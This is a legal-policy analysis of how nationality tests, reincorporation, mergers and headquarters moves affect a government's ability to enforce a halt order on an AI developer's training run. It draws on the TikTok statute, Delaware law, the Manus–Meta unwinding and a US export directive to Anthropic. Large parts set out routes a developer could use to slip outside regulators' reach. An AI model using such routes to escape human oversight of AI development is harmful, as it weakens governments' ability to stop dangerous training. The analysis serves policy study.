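Congress used a much broader definition in the 2024 statute that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act covers four adversary countries: China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company is "controlled by a foreign adversary" if it meets any of these conditions:

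- It is a foreign person that has its domicile, headquarters or principal place of business in an adversary country, or is organised under that country's law.
- Foreign persons of that kind together own at least 20% of it, directly or indirectly.
- It is subject to the direction or control of a person or company that meets either of the first two conditions.

The first condition combines the incorporation test with two versions of the real-seat test, and the other two are control tests. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 12% of a Cayman company headquartered in Singapore, and a Beijing company owns another 9%. Their stakes add up to 21%, so the Cayman company counts as controlled by a foreign adversary, even if the two shareholders have never cooperated and Americans own the other 79%. If the Cayman company gives orders to a Delaware subsidiary, the subsidiary counts too.

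The statute's 20% threshold defines "control" very broadly, since a shareholder of that size often has no control in Lord Parker's sense. The threshold is easier to justify as a measure of exposure to foreign influence. Companies can also structure their ownership to stay just below it. ByteDance, for example, kept 19.9% of TikTok's American business when that business moved into a new joint venture in January 2026.

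For individual shareholders, the definition depends on domicile, not citizenship. In 2024 ByteDance and TikTok told a US appeals court that ByteDance's founder, who owned about 21% of the company, was a Chinese national living in Singapore. If the founder was also legally domiciled there, that 21% would not by itself have met the 20% condition. The statute covered ByteDance anyway because Congress had named the company in it, but for other companies, a shareholder's change of domicile could affect whether the statute applies.

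For companies other than ByteDance and TikTok, meeting the definition leads to a ban only if the president also determines that the app presents a significant threat to national security. The definition covers only platforms with more than a million monthly users. The prohibition applies to app stores and hosting companies that serve users in the United States. Congress could use a broad definition because American officials can enforce the statute at home without a foreign government's help. The US outbound investment rules, which restrict American investment in Chinese AI, also combine several tests.

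### Laws that largely ignore nationality

The European Union's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are established. A provider from outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative inside it, which gives regulators someone to deal with. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

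None of the example developer's three moves would affect these duties. As a Cayman company, or as a Delaware corporation run from Singapore, it would still have to comply if it sold its model in France. It could avoid the duties by leaving the European market. That would be expensive for a company with millions of European customers, but a developer still training its first model might lose nothing. The Act also generally exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. The Act is therefore much better suited to enforcing a withdrawal order than an order to stop training.

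California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. The definition of a developer does not mention charters, headquarters or the nationality of shareholders.

Ownership does matter in one part of SB 53, the revenue threshold, which combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates, meaning the companies that control it, that it controls or that share a controller with it. If the example developer handed its project to the London subsidiary, the subsidiary could not claim to be a small company with no sales. California might still have trouble applying the law to a British company that did all its training in Britain, because its courts need a sufficient connection between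 a defendant and the state.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, states its territorial limits more clearly. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It therefore covers a Cayman company with customers in Manhattan but not an American company that keeps its model entirely out of the state. Neither state law gives officials a general power to halt a training run, but both show that a legislature can regulate a developer without first deciding its nationality.

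### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a non-profit in Berkeley that campaigns to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require monitoring of smaller ones. Large groups of AI chips would have to be in declared facilities that inspectors could check.

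The draft would bind governments, not companies. Each member government would promise not to carry out a prohibited run and not to let anyone within its jurisdiction do so. The draft has no test of corporate nationality. If every country with large data centres joined, it would hardly need one, because a developer that moved from San Francisco to Singapore would face the same ban from a different government.

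Nationality would matter again if the host state did not sign the agreement. Suppose the example developer keeps its Delaware charter and trains a model there. Whether the United States has broken its promise depends on whether "jurisdiction" covers only its territory or also its companies abroad. If the developer has become a Cayman company run from the host state, the American government has a stronger argument that it is no longer responsible for the developer. The draft provides for pressure on countries outside the agreement, but explicitly requiring each member to restrain its own nationals everywhere would close part of the gap.

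### The rules compared

| Rule | Incorporation | Headquarters or management | Ownership or control | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls aimed at China and other embargoed countries | Not used | The company's own headquarters | The ultimate parent's headquarters | American export law covers the chips |
| Exemption for US groups in Singapore and four other countries | Not used | The company's own headquarters | The ultimate parent's headquarters | The supplier files reports |
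| Affiliates Rule (suspended) | Not used | Not used | 50% owned by listed companies | The company is foreign |
| TikTok statute | Yes | Headquarters, domicile or principal place of business | 20% ownership, or direction | Named in the statute, or a presidential finding of a threat |
| EU AI Act | Not used | Not used | Not used | The model is on the EU market |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not used | Not used | Only to add up a group's revenue | A very large model; for RAISE, a link to New York |
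| Draft superintelligence treaty | Not used | Not used | Not used | A member state has jurisdiction |

Officials wrote most of the American nationality rules to identify foreign rivals, especially Chinese ones. The November rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's term for AI. Even the June 2026 order to Anthropic, an American developer, restricted foreign access to its models. None of these rules was meant to stop an American company from moving abroad.

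Congress could reverse the TikTok definition and cover any developer that is organised in the United States, has its headquarters there or is at least 20% American-owned. The example developer would still count as American after all three moves because it is 62% American-owned. Selling new shares would be a slow way to escape the definition. Americans hold 62 million of the developer's 100 million shares, so it would have to sell more than 210 million new shares to foreign buyers to bring the American stake below 20%.

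The definition would also cover many large European and Asian companies that nobody thinks of as American, because Americans own at least 20% of them. If other governments copied the threshold, a company owned in equal parts by shareholders from five countries would have five nationalities, and each government could give it orders. The TikTok statute avoids most of that conflict because it regulates what Americans can download. A halt order on a training run in Singapore would regulate what happens there, so Singapore's government would have far more reason to object.

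American export law already restricts what domestic companies do abroad, but it covers only certain activities. It bars any "US person" from giving certain kinds of help to foreign weapons programmes and advanced chip factories, even when no American goods are involved. The term covers companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone who is in the United States. If the example developer moved its headquarters to Singapore but kept its Delaware charter, it would still be a US person. If it became a Cayman company, it would be covered while it worked from San Francisco. If it changed its charter and also left the country, it would no longer be a US person, however many Americans owned its shares.

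## Reincorporating abroad

Reincorporation changes the country under whose law a company exists. It can be the quickest way to change nationality, because every server, employee and shareholder can stay in place. It rarely frees a developer from a halt order it has already received, since the developer either remains the same legal person or passes its duties to a successor. But it may free the developer from later rules that cover only companies formed under American law.

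### Conversion and continuance

Delaware has two similar procedures for leaving. Section 266 of its General Corporation Law lets a corporation convert into a company formed elsewhere, either in another American state or abroad. Section 390 covers only moves to foreign countries, which it calls transfer, domestication or continuance. The Delaware Code's *Domestication of non-United States entities* lets foreign companies become Delaware corporations, and section 390, in the same subchapter, lets Delaware corporations go the other way. It requires these steps:

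1. The board passes a resolution that names the foreign country and recommends the move.
2. The company gives every shareholder, including those without votes, at least 20 days' notice of a meeting.
3. Holders of a majority of all the voting shares approve, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.
4. The company files a certificate of transfer with Delaware's Secretary of State and pays the fees. When the certificate takes effect, the company stops being a Delaware corporation.

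Leaving used to be much harder because a single shareholder could block the move. The Delaware Code's *Transfer, domestication or continuance of domestic corporations* (2012) required the holders of all the shares to vote in favour. Delaware reduced the requirement to a majority for section 266 in 2022 and for section 390 in 2023. Some investors still have a veto, because if a corporation dates from before August 2023, any restriction on mergers in its charter normally applies to a transfer abroad as well.

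If the example developer's board acts on 2 March, the day after the halt order, its shareholders can meet on 22 March at the earliest. A private company may not need to wait that long, because Delaware lets shareholders with enough votes sign a written consent instead of meeting, unless the charter forbids it. Delaware also processes urgent filings within hours for an extra fee. A listed company usually needs several months because it has to prepare detailed shareholder disclosures, which the US securities regulator may review.

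Section 390 makes no exception for a company under a government order. The Secretary of State only has to confirm that the company has filed the right documents and paid its fees. To keep the developer in Delaware, the government would have to forbid reincorporation in the halt order or ask a court to do so.

Under section 390, the foreign company is the same entity as the old Delaware corporation. It doesn't have to pay off its debts and close down first, and it keeps its property without a transfer. Section 266 works in much the same way. In the text Counsel Stack reproduces, a conversion leaves earlier liabilities unaffected and does not count as a dissolution. Emeritz and Schoenberg report in *Conversion, Domestication, Transfer, and Continuation of Entities under the DGCL* that many companies have used these procedures instead of mergers, and that tax and regulatory changes were among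 their reasons for moving.

Section 390 also lets a corporation become a foreign company while keeping its Delaware charter. Delaware then treats it as a single entity that exists under the laws of both Delaware and the foreign country. This would not help a developer trying to escape American rules, because the company would still be American under the incorporation test.

### What the receiving state must allow

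The receiving state also has to accept the company. According to Mourant's *Transfer by way of continuation into the Cayman Islands*, a foreign company can continue there only if its home law and its own charter permit the move. The Cayman Registrar of Companies must know of no public-interest reason to refuse, and a director must declare that the company can pay its debts and is not moving to defraud its creditors.

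A request from Washington might give the Registrar a reason to refuse, especially because the United Kingdom is responsible for the islands' foreign relations. But the declaration about creditors would not stop a solvent developer that wants to go on training.

The developer would become an "exempted company", the usual form for businesses that operate outside the Cayman Islands. According to the law firm Conyers (2025), an exempted company may not do business in Cayman without a licence, except to further its business elsewhere. That could make it harder for the developer to build up substantial Cayman business to qualify for British diplomatic protection under Article 9.

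Other countries are more selective. Singapore has accepted foreign companies since 2017, but generally only those that meet two of three conditions: more than S$10 million in assets, more than S$10 million in annual revenue, or more than 50 employees. Its registry says an application can take up to two months. Germany's conversion procedure is open to companies from the European Economic Area but not to American ones. The United Kingdom had no such procedure in 2024, when an expert panel recommended creating one. In a country without one, a developer has to set up a new company and move its shares or assets into it.

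### Merger into a foreign company

The example developer could instead create an empty Cayman company and merge into it. Under the Delaware Code's *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations* and the sections that follow it, the developer's board must approve a merger agreement, and holders of a majority of the voting shares must then adopt it. Cayman law normally requires two-thirds of the votes in the Cayman company, all of which the developer controls. Both Delaware and Cayman law must permit the merger.

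The Delaware corporation ceases to exist when the merger takes effect. The Cayman company survives and automatically takes over its property, debts and duties. It must agree to accept legal papers in Delaware in cases about the old corporation's obligations.

A private company can complete a merger in weeks, although its contracts may delay the process. A data centre lease or software licence may forbid the developer from transferring it to another company, and the other party may argue that the merger counts as a transfer. A conversion carries less of this risk because the developer remains the same legal person.

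### A new foreign parent

In an inversion, a company becomes a subsidiary of a new foreign parent that has largely the same shareholders. Companies usually do this by merger, because some shareholders might refuse to swap their shares voluntarily. For example, a new Cayman parent sets up a temporary Delaware subsidiary, which merges into the developer. The developer survives, and its shareholders' stock becomes stock in the Cayman parent.

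The developer's board and holders of a majority of its voting shares have to approve reincorporation abroad. Delaware lets some corporations create a parent holding company without a shareholder vote, but only if the holding company is also a Delaware corporation.

After an inversion, the developer is still a Delaware corporation and the halt order still binds it. Its immediate owner is a Cayman company, but the Americans who held 62% of the developer now hold 62% of the parent. The result of a control test would therefore depend on whether officials looked beyond the immediate owner. US tax law often still treats such a parent as American.

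| Route | Approval by the developer | Likely time | Does the developer survive? | Whom does the earlier halt order bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion or continuance | Board and majority of voting shares | Days or weeks if private, months if listed | Yes, as a Cayman company | The Cayman company |
| Merger into a Cayman company | Board and majority of voting shares | Weeks if private, months if listed | No | The Cayman company, as successor |
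| New Cayman parent | Board and majority of voting shares | Weeks if private, months if listed | Yes, as a Delaware corporation | The Delaware corporation, but not automatically its parent |

The shareholder vote may be a more serious obstacle than the paperwork. Investors might fear fines, the loss of American government contracts or a long dispute with Washington. But if the founders hold most of the votes, the other investors may be unable to stop them.

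### Debts, lawsuits and existing orders

A continuance does not interrupt lawsuits, and under section 390 the company keeps its "debts, liabilities and duties". The law that applied to earlier events continues to apply to them. The company must also appoint Delaware's Secretary of State to receive legal papers in cases about obligations from its time as a Delaware corporation. A government that wants to enforce the order of 1 March can therefore serve papers on the Secretary of State even after the company has closed every American office.

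Under the Cayman Islands' *Companies Act (2026 Revision)* (2026), a foreign company that moves its registration there by continuation does not become a new legal entity, and cases that could have been brought or continued against it before the move can still go ahead. A merger does not end a pending case either. Delaware lets the case proceed as if the merger had not happened, or with the surviving company as the new party. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 25(c) likewise lets a federal case continue against a party that has transferred its interest, or lets the court bring in the new owner.

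If a court issued the halt order, as Anthropic proposed to California, it would probably be an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. In federal courts, under Rule 65(d), an injunction binds only the parties to the case, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else who acts in concert with them, and only if they have actual notice of it.

After a conversion, the Cayman company is still the party that the court ordered to stop. Its executives in San Francisco are still its officers, so they risk punishment for contempt if they ignore the injunction. After an inversion, the new parent is not a party, but the injunction would bind the parent if it knew about the order and helped the developer continue the forbidden run.

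Rule 65(d) also requires an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. If the order names only one training run, the developer can argue that a new run with a different model is not covered. To prevent this, the judge would have to forbid a clearly defined type of training.

An order from a government agency is not an injunction, and disobeying it is contempt of court only if the agency has obtained a court order to enforce it. In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), the Supreme Court held that the words "successors and assigns" in a US labour board order did not by themselves bind every later owner of the company. Whether the order bound a new owner depended on that owner's relationship with the old company and on what the new owner did.

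### Golden State Bottling

The Supreme Court went further in *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973). The labour board had ordered Golden State, a soft drinks company, to reinstate a driver it had unlawfully dismissed and pay the driver's lost wages. Golden State then sold its bottling business to All American Beverages, which knew about the order and ran the business much as before. The board ordered All American to reinstate the driver and made both companies liable for the wages.

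All American argued that Rule 65(d) protected it because it had not been a party to the original case. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a genuine buyer can be bound if it takes over the business knowing that the seller has not yet remedied the wrong. The Court considered this fair because the buyer could have negotiated a lower price or made the seller promise to cover the cost. The buyer was also entitled to a hearing on whether it was a successor and had known about the order.

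*Golden State* isn't needed after a conversion, because the company remains the same legal person, or after a merger, because the successor takes on the old company's duties by statute. It would be most useful if the developer sold its model and research team to another company, which would otherwise start with no duties under the order.

The case helps a home state but has limits. It concerned an employee who would otherwise have lost a remedy, and the Court relied heavily on the aims of labour law. A judge might find the public's interest in stopping a dangerous training run at least as strong, but would first need evidence that the buyer had taken over substantially the same project. All American was also an American business, easily subject to the courts' jurisdiction. An American court may lack jurisdiction over a buyer with no presence or dealings in the United States, even if the buyer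 knew about the order.

### An order already served and a general rule

An order addressed to the developer applies to a particular legal person, while a general rule applies to whoever fits its definition at the time. Suppose Congress forbids any company organised under American law to train a model above a certain size anywhere in the world. The example developer starts a training run above that size in Singapore, converts into a Cayman company a month later and then starts another.

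The United States can still punish the developer for training during that month, because section 390 preserves earlier liabilities and duties. But section 390 does not keep the company American for the purpose of future duties. The developer no longer fits the definition when it starts the second run, so the general rule does not cover that run.

The outcome is less clear when a statute lets officials issue halt orders only to American companies. A developer that reincorporates abroad after receiving a halt order could argue that the order lost its legal basis when the company became foreign. The government could reply that the order was valid when it was issued, and that a company should not be able to cancel it by filing a certificate.

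If a court issued the halt order, the developer would be unwise to rely on its own view of whether the order still applies after the move. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 60(b)(5) lets a party ask a court to end an order that is no longer fair to keep applying, but the party normally has to obey until the court agrees. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld contempt convictions against civil rights protesters who had marched in defiance of an injunction without first challenging it in court, even though they had serious constitutional objections to it.

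An order that expires every 90 days would be weaker, because officials who had to issue a new one after the developer reincorporated abroad would need authority over it as a foreign company. Congress could avoid this problem by basing every renewal on the developer's nationality on the date of the first order.

### Aguas del Tunari

In *Aguas del Tunari v. Bolivia*, an investment tribunal had to decide what changes when a company moves from one country's law to another's. In 1999 Bolivia gave Aguas del Tunari, a Bolivian company, a 40-year concession to run water and sewerage services in the city of Cochabamba. Bechtel, an American engineering group, held 55% of Aguas del Tunari's shares through a Cayman company.

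In December 1999 the Cayman company became a Luxembourg company. Its owners also put Dutch companies above it, as part of a joint venture between Bechtel and the Italian company Edison. Large protests over water prices followed in Cochabamba, and the concession collapsed in April 2000. Aguas del Tunari brought a claim over the events that led to the concession's cancellation, as UNCTAD's *Aguas del Tunari v. Bolivia* records. It relied on Bolivia's investment treaty with the Netherlands, which covered Bolivian companies that Dutch nationals controlled directly or indirectly.

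Bolivia objected that the reorganisation had broken the terms of the concession, which limited changes to the founding shareholders' stakes. In ICSID's *Decision on Respondent's Objections to Jurisdiction* (2005), the tribunal treated the Luxembourg company as a continuation of the Cayman one. The company had changed its governing law and nationality but was the same shareholder and still held the same shares.

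Aguas del Tunari relied on Dutch companies higher up its ownership chain to bring its claim under the Dutch treaty, since the move to Luxembourg alone was not enough. Two of the three arbitrators held that those companies controlled it because their shareholdings gave them the legal power to do so. The third, José Luis Alberro-Semerena, would have required proof of actual control. *After the Water War* (de Gramont, 2006) reports that the investors settled soon after the decision without receiving any payment. Later tribunals have rejected some claims as an abuse of process because the investors changed nationality when a dispute was already foreseeable.

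The decision bound only the parties, and it concerned a concession and a treaty, not a regulator's order. Its reasoning about continuity would still help a home state. Bechtel's company kept its stake in the concession because it was still the same legal person. A developer that keeps its patents, chip contracts and data centre leases for the same reason can hardly deny that it is the company named in the halt order.

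### Langdock's move to Germany

Langdock, a Berlin start-up that sells businesses access to AI models, moved its parent company out of the United States in 2026. Its reorganisation is a realistic example of the work involved, although no government had ordered the company to stop anything.

In June 2026 it emerged that an American company, Langdock Inc., owned all of the German company that ran the service. By September the founders had replaced the American parent with a German one. Steiger (2026), in *Langdock wieder unter deutscher Flagge, aber wer kontrolliert das KI-Startup?*, reconstructed the steps:

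- Langdock took a shelf company, which is a ready-made company that has not yet done any business, and renamed it Langdock Holding SE. An SE is a European company form available throughout the EU.
- The new holding company took over all the shares in the German operating company from Langdock Inc.
- Langdock Inc. became an American limited liability company, Langdock LLC.
- Two German trust companies now hold at least some of the shares in the new parent on behalf of others. The three founders own both trust companies through their personal investment firms.

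Langdock created a separate legal person and transferred the business to it rather than converting its American parent into a German company, probably because German law has no procedure for converting American companies.

If the United States had previously ordered Langdock Inc. to halt a project, the order would have continued to bind the American company. The new German parent would have been bound only if it had knowingly helped to break the order or a court had treated it as a successor. A new parent is therefore less likely to be bound by an earlier order than an existing parent that converts into a foreign company.

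Reincorporating abroad is also expensive. Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026) put the cost in the millions and called the move highly unusual. Codesphere, another technology company, similarly moved from an American parent to a German SE. YPOG, the law firm that advised Codesphere, says the work included transferring the American governance rules to the new company and replacing the employee share plan with stock options. An AI developer with thousands of employees would have far more of this work, and staff who disliked the new terms could leave.

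Langdock moved to Germany for commercial and political reasons. It wants to become a large European cloud provider and plans to invest in its own data centre to increase digital sovereignty, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Start-up Langdock verlegt Sitz nach Deutschland* (2026). Steiger suspects that most of its customers care less about avoiding American AI than about being confident that their use of it complies with regulations. Langdock still relies mainly on American computing and AI services.

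The operating company was German under the incorporation test before and after the reorganisation. The reorganisation mainly changed who controlled the company, which is still partly unclear. Langdock says that founders and employees based in Europe hold 80% of the shares. Steiger notes that the founders hold more than 75% directly and indirectly, but that other people may be entitled to some of the profits under the trust arrangement. Langdock still lists the American investors General Catalyst and Y Combinator as its main backers, without explaining what happened to their stakes. An official applying a control test would need the trust agreements as well as the public register.

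### The example developer on the day after

Suppose the example developer's shareholders approve the move on 22 March and the company becomes a Cayman company on 24 March. On 25 March the same people still work in the same San Francisco office, and the same Americans still own 62% of the shares.

| Test | Nationality on 25 March | What follows for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Cayman Islands | Rules that cover only American-formed companies no longer apply to the developer's new conduct |
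| Article 9 on diplomatic protection | United States, while the Cayman company is only a shell | Britain has no good basis for protesting on the developer's behalf |
| Real seat or *Hertz* nerve center | United States | A statute based on headquarters or management still covers it |
| Control, with a majority threshold | United States | A statute based on ownership still covers it |

The order of 1 March still binds the developer, whichever test the statute uses, and the government can enforce it against the developer's staff and property in the United States.

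The conversion changed the parent's nationality but not the London subsidiary's. The United States can still order the parent to use its shares to stop a training run in London. After 24 March, though, that order would be addressed to a Cayman company, and Britain may be more willing to object to it than to an order addressed to a Delaware corporation.

On its own, the conversion gives the developer very little protection from a halt order in March. It becomes more valuable if the managers leave San Francisco later in the year, because the developer would then be foreign under both the incorporation test and the real-seat test.

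## Moving the headquarters and the staff

A company's board can usually move its headquarters abroad without a shareholder vote or a change to its charter. Such a move is harder in practice than a conversion, because people have to emigrate and the company has to get its models and data to them. Two government interventions in 2026 help show what moving changes. China made the American company Meta give up Manus, a start-up that had left China for Singapore. The United States cut off foreign access to two models made by Anthropic, which had not moved.

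### From Beijing to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports with little supervision. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* traces it to Xiao Hong, who founded a software company in Wuhan around 2015. Engineers at a later company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, developed the early version of Manus, and Xiao still held 28% of that company in early 2025. The group's Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., dates from about 2023, about two years before the group moved its headquarters to Singapore. Google's app store lists that company as the developer of Manus.

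The ownership above these companies is less clear. Chambers could not verify the name of a Cayman holding company mentioned in press reports. In CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction* (2026), three lawyers at the Chinese firm JT&N say that a differently named company, Beijing Red Butterfly Technology, launched the product. Its founder and investors held their shares through companies in the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong. Both accounts place the early work in China.

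Manus opened to invited users in March 2025, and demand was so high that people resold their invitation codes. Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment that spring, and one of its partners joined the board. In the summer the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and laid off staff in China. According to the JT&N lawyers, the headquarters moved first, while the core business was still in Beijing. Key staff and technology followed in stages, until the Chinese companies had only minor business left. By December Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

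This was a real move, since by the end of 2025 the company that operated Manus was Singaporean under the incorporation test and its management was in Singapore. The control test gives no clear answer because the full list of shareholders is not public.

### Meta's purchase and the Chinese review

On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta, the Delaware corporation that owns Facebook, and would keep operating from Singapore. Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that Meta completed the purchase that month. The companies never disclosed the price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. According to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026), Meta said that no Chinese owner would keep a stake and that Manus would end its services and operations in China.

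On 8 January China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with the rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned the two founders about possible breaches of the foreign investment rules and told them not to leave the country.

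The Next Web describes the restriction as an exit ban. Chambers points out that the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported it, called it guidance, not a formal ban, and that the commerce ministry said on 2 April it was not aware of the matter. The distinction may have made little difference to the two people in Beijing, but it means that no published decision identifies the legal ground for keeping them there.

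### The order of 27 April

The order is one sentence long, gives no reasons and does not name the parties. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* (2026) translates it as a decision to "block the foreign acquisition of the Manus project" and a requirement that the parties unwind the deal.

Chambers reads the word "project" as a possible sign that officials were reviewing more than the shares of one Singapore company, perhaps including the technology, the team and the earlier move out of China. The other English versions give this reading less support. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) has "foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project", where the project seems to be the purchase. The version quoted in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026), from the German broadcaster DW, does not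 contain the word.

The office that issued the order runs China's security review of foreign investment, under rules that took effect in January 2021. UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator* has an English text. The main provisions work like this:

- Article 2 covers investment that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" within Chinese territory, including the purchase of a domestic company's shares or assets.
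- Article 4 requires investors to file before they take control of a business in fields such as key technologies or important internet services. More than 50% of the shares is control, and so is a smaller stake with significant influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.
- Article 12 forbids a prohibited investment. If the investor has already made it, the parties must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation.

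A full review can take 105 working days, and officials can extend it. Because Article 12 also covers completed deals, Meta gained no legal protection by closing the purchase before the review. The parties could not appeal, since China's Foreign Investment Law makes review decisions final. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) calls the decision the first publicly confirmed use of the mechanism to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

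### What China relied on

China did not publicly claim Manus as a Chinese national. The security review rules did not require it to, because they apply to foreign investment in China and Meta is plainly a foreign investor. It is harder to explain how the purchase of a Singapore company could be an investment in China. The announcement did not explain this, as Trivium China's *Beijing orders unwinding of Meta-Manus deal* (2026) noted the next day.

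The JT&N lawyers argue that officials could review the move and the sale as a single arrangement, because the group took a business out of a Chinese company and then sold it to a foreign buyer. Chambers similarly argues that the work done in China gave the government a territorial connection, and that Meta's purchase only prompted officials to act on it.

*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) comes closer to a claim of nationality. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks officials probably saw the move to Singapore as a restructuring that did not change the Chinese character of the business, because its technology, founders, engineers and data all had Chinese roots. None of the three usual tests of corporate nationality depends on where a company's product came from. Chambers makes a similar suggestion when it refers to the "regulatory nationality" of a technology project. All these lawyers are inferring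 the officials' reasoning from a one-sentence order, so their accounts are informed guesses.

The single-arrangement theory seems better than a test based on Chinese roots. It relies on acts that took place on Chinese territory, and only about six months separated the move from the sale. The theory would be weaker if a company had spent five years in Singapore and rebuilt its product there. A roots test could treat even that company as Chinese forever.

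Governments also block deals between foreign companies without claiming either company as their own. In 2001 the European Commission prohibited a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, because of its expected effects on competition in Europe. China could have made a similar argument about effects on its own security.

China's technology export controls apply to a technology wherever its owner is incorporated, and Geopolitechs notes that many lawyers had expected Beijing to use them. But the catalogue entry that seemed most relevant is narrow. Chambers explains that, for technologies such as speech recognition and AI interfaces, it covers only those designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. An investment review did not require officials to prove that Manus's software met that description.

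The order had practical force partly because the founders had gone back to Beijing. Harry Blackmer, by contrast, had stayed in Paris, out of reach of American officials. If Xiao and Ji had stayed in Singapore, China would have had to rely for leverage on the company's Chinese investors and on Meta's large advertising business with Chinese companies. The public record doesn't show which of these pressures persuaded Meta to give way. The parties unwound the deal without a court deciding whether China had jurisdiction.

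### The unwinding

Meta cut Manus off from its internal data systems at the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early backers, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, planned to buy the company back for $2 billion. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which would have reversed both the sale and its change of nationality.

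On 11 August, during its separation from Meta, Manus said it would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December, and gave them until 23 August to back it up (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). That month, Executive Digest's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) summarised a *Financial Times* report that Beijing was planning to lift the travel ban on Manus's founders. By early September, Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

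China has since gained clearer powers over a company's departure. Regulations on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026 (main articles translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*). Article 13 forbids investors to transfer prohibited technology by sending technical staff to work abroad, giving guidance across borders or training people abroad. They need permission to transfer restricted technology in these ways. Article 15 provides for security reviews of outbound investments and related asset transfers. Since 15 September, China has also been able to stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security (Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026)). A founder who copied Manus's move today could face action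 before any foreign buyer appeared.

The case is a limited precedent for halt orders because China stopped a sale but did not order Manus to stop developing or selling its product, or to move back. A developer under a halt order would have more reason to resist than Meta had, because it would have to give up the work itself, while Meta could comply by handing over a company in return for money.

### The American order to Anthropic

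On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that immediately required it to have a licence to export or transfer its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement covered transfers to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

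The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. A licensing rule about foreigners therefore had the effect of a worldwide withdrawal order, although it did not ban training. Anthropic complied but disagreed with the directive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

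The government lifted the licence requirement in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped it for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Fable 5 was still restricted. A letter of 30 June withdrew the requirement for both models, 18 days after it began, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

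The department did not give up the power it had claimed. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process for new releases.

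### The legal objections

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had often sent such letters to stop chip sales to specific customers linked to China, but had never sent one this broad.

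According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how this second power justifies a ban on Canadians or on an engineer in San Francisco with a foreign passport.

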